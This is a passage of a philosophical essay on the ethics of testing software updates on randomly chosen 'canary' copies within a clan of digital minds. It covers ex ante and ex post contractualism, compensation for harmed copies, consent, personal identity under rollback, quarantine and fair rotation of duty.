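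*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), the risky vaccine has a higher expected value for every child, 9.99 against 8. Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children will die, because he could justify the choice to each child as being in that child's interest at the time. The ex post view favours the first vaccine, because someone will almost certainly die under the risky one, and that death is worse than anyone's paralysed leg.

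Frick's reasoning favours the canary draw, but Rüger has a counterexample. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box and kill the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but leave the hostages slightly disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view favours letting the hostage in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque.

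If canaries are chosen by lot, no copy knows its role until the draw. Suppose an update would improve every copy's life by 0.01 on the same scale, and a flaw would reduce a canary's life to 0. Before the draw, each copy expects to gain 0.0098 from the trial, but afterwards a canary expects to lose about 0.09. The clan could therefore get every copy to agree in advance to trials that no canary would accept once it knew its role.

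A stricter rule would allow a trial only if the canaries would still expect to gain after losing the draw. With a 1 percent risk of ruin, the update would have to improve their lives by at least 0.1. A cure for a spreading delusion might easily pass, but a slightly faster way to file invoices would not. If an update falls short, the clan could look for a way to reduce the risk, pay the canaries enough to make up the difference, or give up the update.

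A copy that is chosen as the canary by lot isn't entitled to a new draw. Rüger argues that once we have chosen between two equally good options, learning who the losers are is no reason to switch, because switching would arbitrarily favour them over the people who would lose under the other option.

On the ex post view, whether a trial is justified also depends on whether the canaries would fail together. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that this view should count a harm in full only if it is foreseeable, meaning that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer it. If each of 1,000 canaries has an independent 1 percent chance of ruin, at least one is almost certain to be ruined. If instead there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would ruin them all, there is a 99 percent chance that none is ruined. The ex post objection to the second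 trial could therefore be much weaker, although each canary's risk is the same. But if a clan tests 300 updates, each with an independent 1 percent chance of such a flaw, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one group of canaries is ruined. Contractualists judge general principles, so the clan would have to justify the whole programme of trials.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. If the flaw is already in the update, the 1 percent figure may reflect only the clan's ignorance. On this view, a clan presumably could not dismiss a canary's complaint on the ground that nobody had looked for the flaw.

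### What a harmed canary is owed

Endörfer objects that the ex ante view does too little for people who end up harmed. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Society could promise $500,000 to anyone the debris hits, or give each of the ten million 50 cents and the injured nothing more. Both schemes have the same expected value, so on the ex ante view a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer the $500,000, and would prefer the small payment if it rose to a dollar. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb that his dollar settles the matter.

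By the same calculation, a clan could give every copy $5 before the draw and nothing more to the canaries that an update destroys. Defenders of the ex ante view might add a duty to help the injured. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergencies, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. But if it restores him fully, the ex post view could allow air travel too, so the ex ante view loses the advantage of being less restrictive. A firm promise of full care would therefore make a canary trial easier to justify on either view.

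A damaged emulation could need care for a long time. Sandberg told Live Science that early emulations might be brain-damaged and that we would have a duty to look after them. BioEdge quotes his warning that if we are not allowed to switch off a biological human in some condition, we are not allowed to switch off an emulation in the same condition. We could end up with many "patients" who need costly care and have no realistic chance of a cure.

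Running the patients slowly would cut the cost, because Hanson expects the price of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed. A copy slowed from 1,000 times human speed to ordinary human speed would cost about a thousandth as much to run. But a canary in distress would suffer just as much in each hour of its own time, so the clan should instead pause it until a treatment is available.

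A damaged canary may not be able to choose for itself. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's concern that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes, or have an existence "not worth experiencing". The canary's unexposed twin would be a good person to ask, but if the twin would have to pay for the canary's care out of its own wages, it shouldn't decide alone.

The clan may have to choose between repairing one canary and making later trials safer. Frick discusses a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would use up money that could reduce 100 other miners' risk of death from 3 to 1 percent. He would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a claim, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save 20 on average, and Frick accepts that saving enough lives should at some point outweigh Jones's claim. Rüger thinks that the ex post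 view might also favor rescuing Jones when there are 100 others, since the safety work has only about a 60 percent chance of saving two or more.

If nobody can repair a canary yet, the clan can store it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe some early AIs compensation for restrictions placed on them for public safety. Saving the AIs' states would let them receive it later, when strict precautions are no longer necessary. Bostrom and Shulman think storage might reasonably take about 0.1 percent of the budget for running AIs. A clan should store the damaged canary as well as its healthy state from before the trial, since a fresh copy of the healthy state might be somebody else, not the one owed compensation. An outside trustee should hold the compensation money, because a stored canary can't object if the clan forgets its promise.

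### Consent that proves little

A clan might also manufacture the consent it needs. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even AIs as capable as adult humans. Designers could build AIs that consent, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand and form "an enormous exploited underclass". Suppose one mind in 10,000 would serve as a canary for almost nothing. Volunteers that rare could fill only a few places if they were human, but a digital volunteer could be copied to fill every place, and nobody else could then earn a decent wage for taking the risk.

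Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give a mind particular motives, but they would avoid creating one that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. A clan should therefore find out both whether its canaries agreed to a trial and what the trial is like for them. Canaries that accept everything would also be poor at revealing harm, because they would seldom complain.

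Canaries depend on the clan for much more than wages. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, counts someone as vulnerable if they need something to flourish, only one other party can supply it, and that party is free to refuse. A canary is vulnerable in this sense to a clan that controls its hardware, contacts and saved states, because the clan can refuse it almost everything it needs.

Chomanski doubts that review boards, the committees that approve research on people, would protect emulations well, because there is little solid evidence about how well they protect people. He would let emulations buy protection from competing agencies, or choose their citizenship, so they wouldn't have to rely on any one institution's goodwill. But a quarantined canary can't easily change agencies, and if Hanson is right about wages, it could hardly afford one. It would need to choose an agency before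 the trial, the clan would need to pay for it, and the agency's inspectors would need the right to enter the quarantine.

### Leaving a trial

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out rules for medical research on people, requires researchers to minimise risk, let volunteers withdraw at any time, and ensure treatment and compensation for anyone the research harms. The closest parallels to a canary trial are first-in-human trials, in which people receive a drug that nobody has taken before, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

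Minimising risk means exposing no more canaries than necessary. If the likely flaws would affect every copy alike, the clan should start with a single canary, much as experts recommended for human trials after the TGN1412 trial. In the earlier example, this would reduce the average number of ruined copies from 10 to 0.01. The clan could add canaries later to learn about other circumstances.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange. A patient who leaves a drug trial stops taking the drug and keeps his memories. If a canary leaves by rollback, the copy that asked to leave stops running. Whether it has died depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

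In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes sleeping pills that erase the memory of the last half hour before sleep. Few people would regard taking one as dying. On his view, what matters is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, so rolling a canary back one day would be much like giving it the pill. Rolling it back eight months would be worse, particularly if it had married during those months, and erasing thirty years would be close to death. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation could have a "partial death" if someone restored it without its latest memories.

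Other views of identity give different answers. If a person is a single unbroken stream of experience, even a one-day rollback ends one person and starts another. If a person is a particular physical thing, such as a body, loading the saved state into the canary's own hardware leaves the canary alive with amnesia, but loading it into another machine and switching off the old one kills the canary. A copy that identifies with the whole clan might not mind either.

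The clan needs a rule that does little damage if its view of identity is wrong. It could let a departing canary choose between keeping the update but taking no more tests, having engineers remove the update but leave its memories, going into storage, and accepting rollback. Even after a rollback, the clan should store the canary's final state. Sandberg describes death as irreversible, and a later generation could restart the stored copy, so the rollback may not amount to death. If the copy is restarted, two copies would have a claim to the same job and marriage, so the agreement made before the trial should cover what happens to both.

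Some canaries may agree to rollback beforehand and refuse it afterwards. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. She might feel that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that the older man can't release her from it.

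On this reasoning, the canary's earlier agreement still binds the clan, however much the canary has changed. But if the canary has become someone else, its earlier self agreed to end a life that wasn't its own. Storing the canary would protect the other copies without requiring the clan to decide whether the canary has become someone else, though it would still take away the canary's freedom.

### Life in quarantine

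A volunteer in a challenge trial can stop giving blood samples, but he may have to stay in isolation until he is no longer infectious. Similarly, a canary with a harmful and persuasive idea could leave the study but would have to stay in quarantine.

Quarantine can be less lonely for copies than for people. Hanson expects whole teams of ems to be copied together, and many ems to socialise mainly with their teammates. Confining a team together would spare its members much of the hardship of isolation, but any healthy members would be more likely to catch the idea.

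The clan also controls how long quarantine feels. A copy run at a thousandth of its usual speed would experience 30 days as about 43 minutes. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. A slowed copy would avoid boredom, but it would have only 43 minutes to prepare an appeal, and its friends outside would have lived through a month without it. The copy should therefore be the one to choose its speed.

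Appeals are difficult because the quarantined copy's arguments may be what the clan is trying to contain. Hanson describes a "safe" in which two copies can talk privately and send out only one bit of information. A copy of a judge could enter, hear the whole case and answer "release" or "keep". But the judge's copy would then have to stay inside or end.

In the earlier example of sentinel tests, more than 99 percent of alarms were false, so most of the copies that such a clan confined would be healthy. These healthy copies would lose their freedom solely for the benefit of others. Every confined copy should therefore get full pay for the time, whether or not it turns out to hold the idea.

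### Taking turns

If a clan of a million draws 1,000 canaries at random for each update, then after 1,000 updates the copies will have served an average of once each. But about 37 percent will never have served, and about 26 percent will have served at least twice. A fairer method is to put all the copies in random order and call nobody again until everyone has served.

The clan has to keep the list outside the copies' memories. If it rolled its canaries back after every trial, it could use the same copy 100 times, and each time the copy would believe it was serving for the first time.

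New copies complicate the list. If a canary copies itself ten times after a bad trial, all ten copies will remember the trial. If all of them were exempt, one month of service would excuse any number of future copies, and more of the burden would fall on members who copy themselves less. But if none were exempt, minds that remember a terrible month would have to serve another. The clan could call them last, after every copy that doesn't remember serving.

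Canaries that stay ahead of the rest of their clan to give warning of delayed faults can't easily take short turns, because each replacement first has to catch up. If the canaries are 30 days ahead, a replacement could catch up in 30 days by running twice as fast as the others, provided that its exposure to whatever might cause harm also doubled. The canary it replaced could then pause for 30 days and rejoin the clan level with everyone else.
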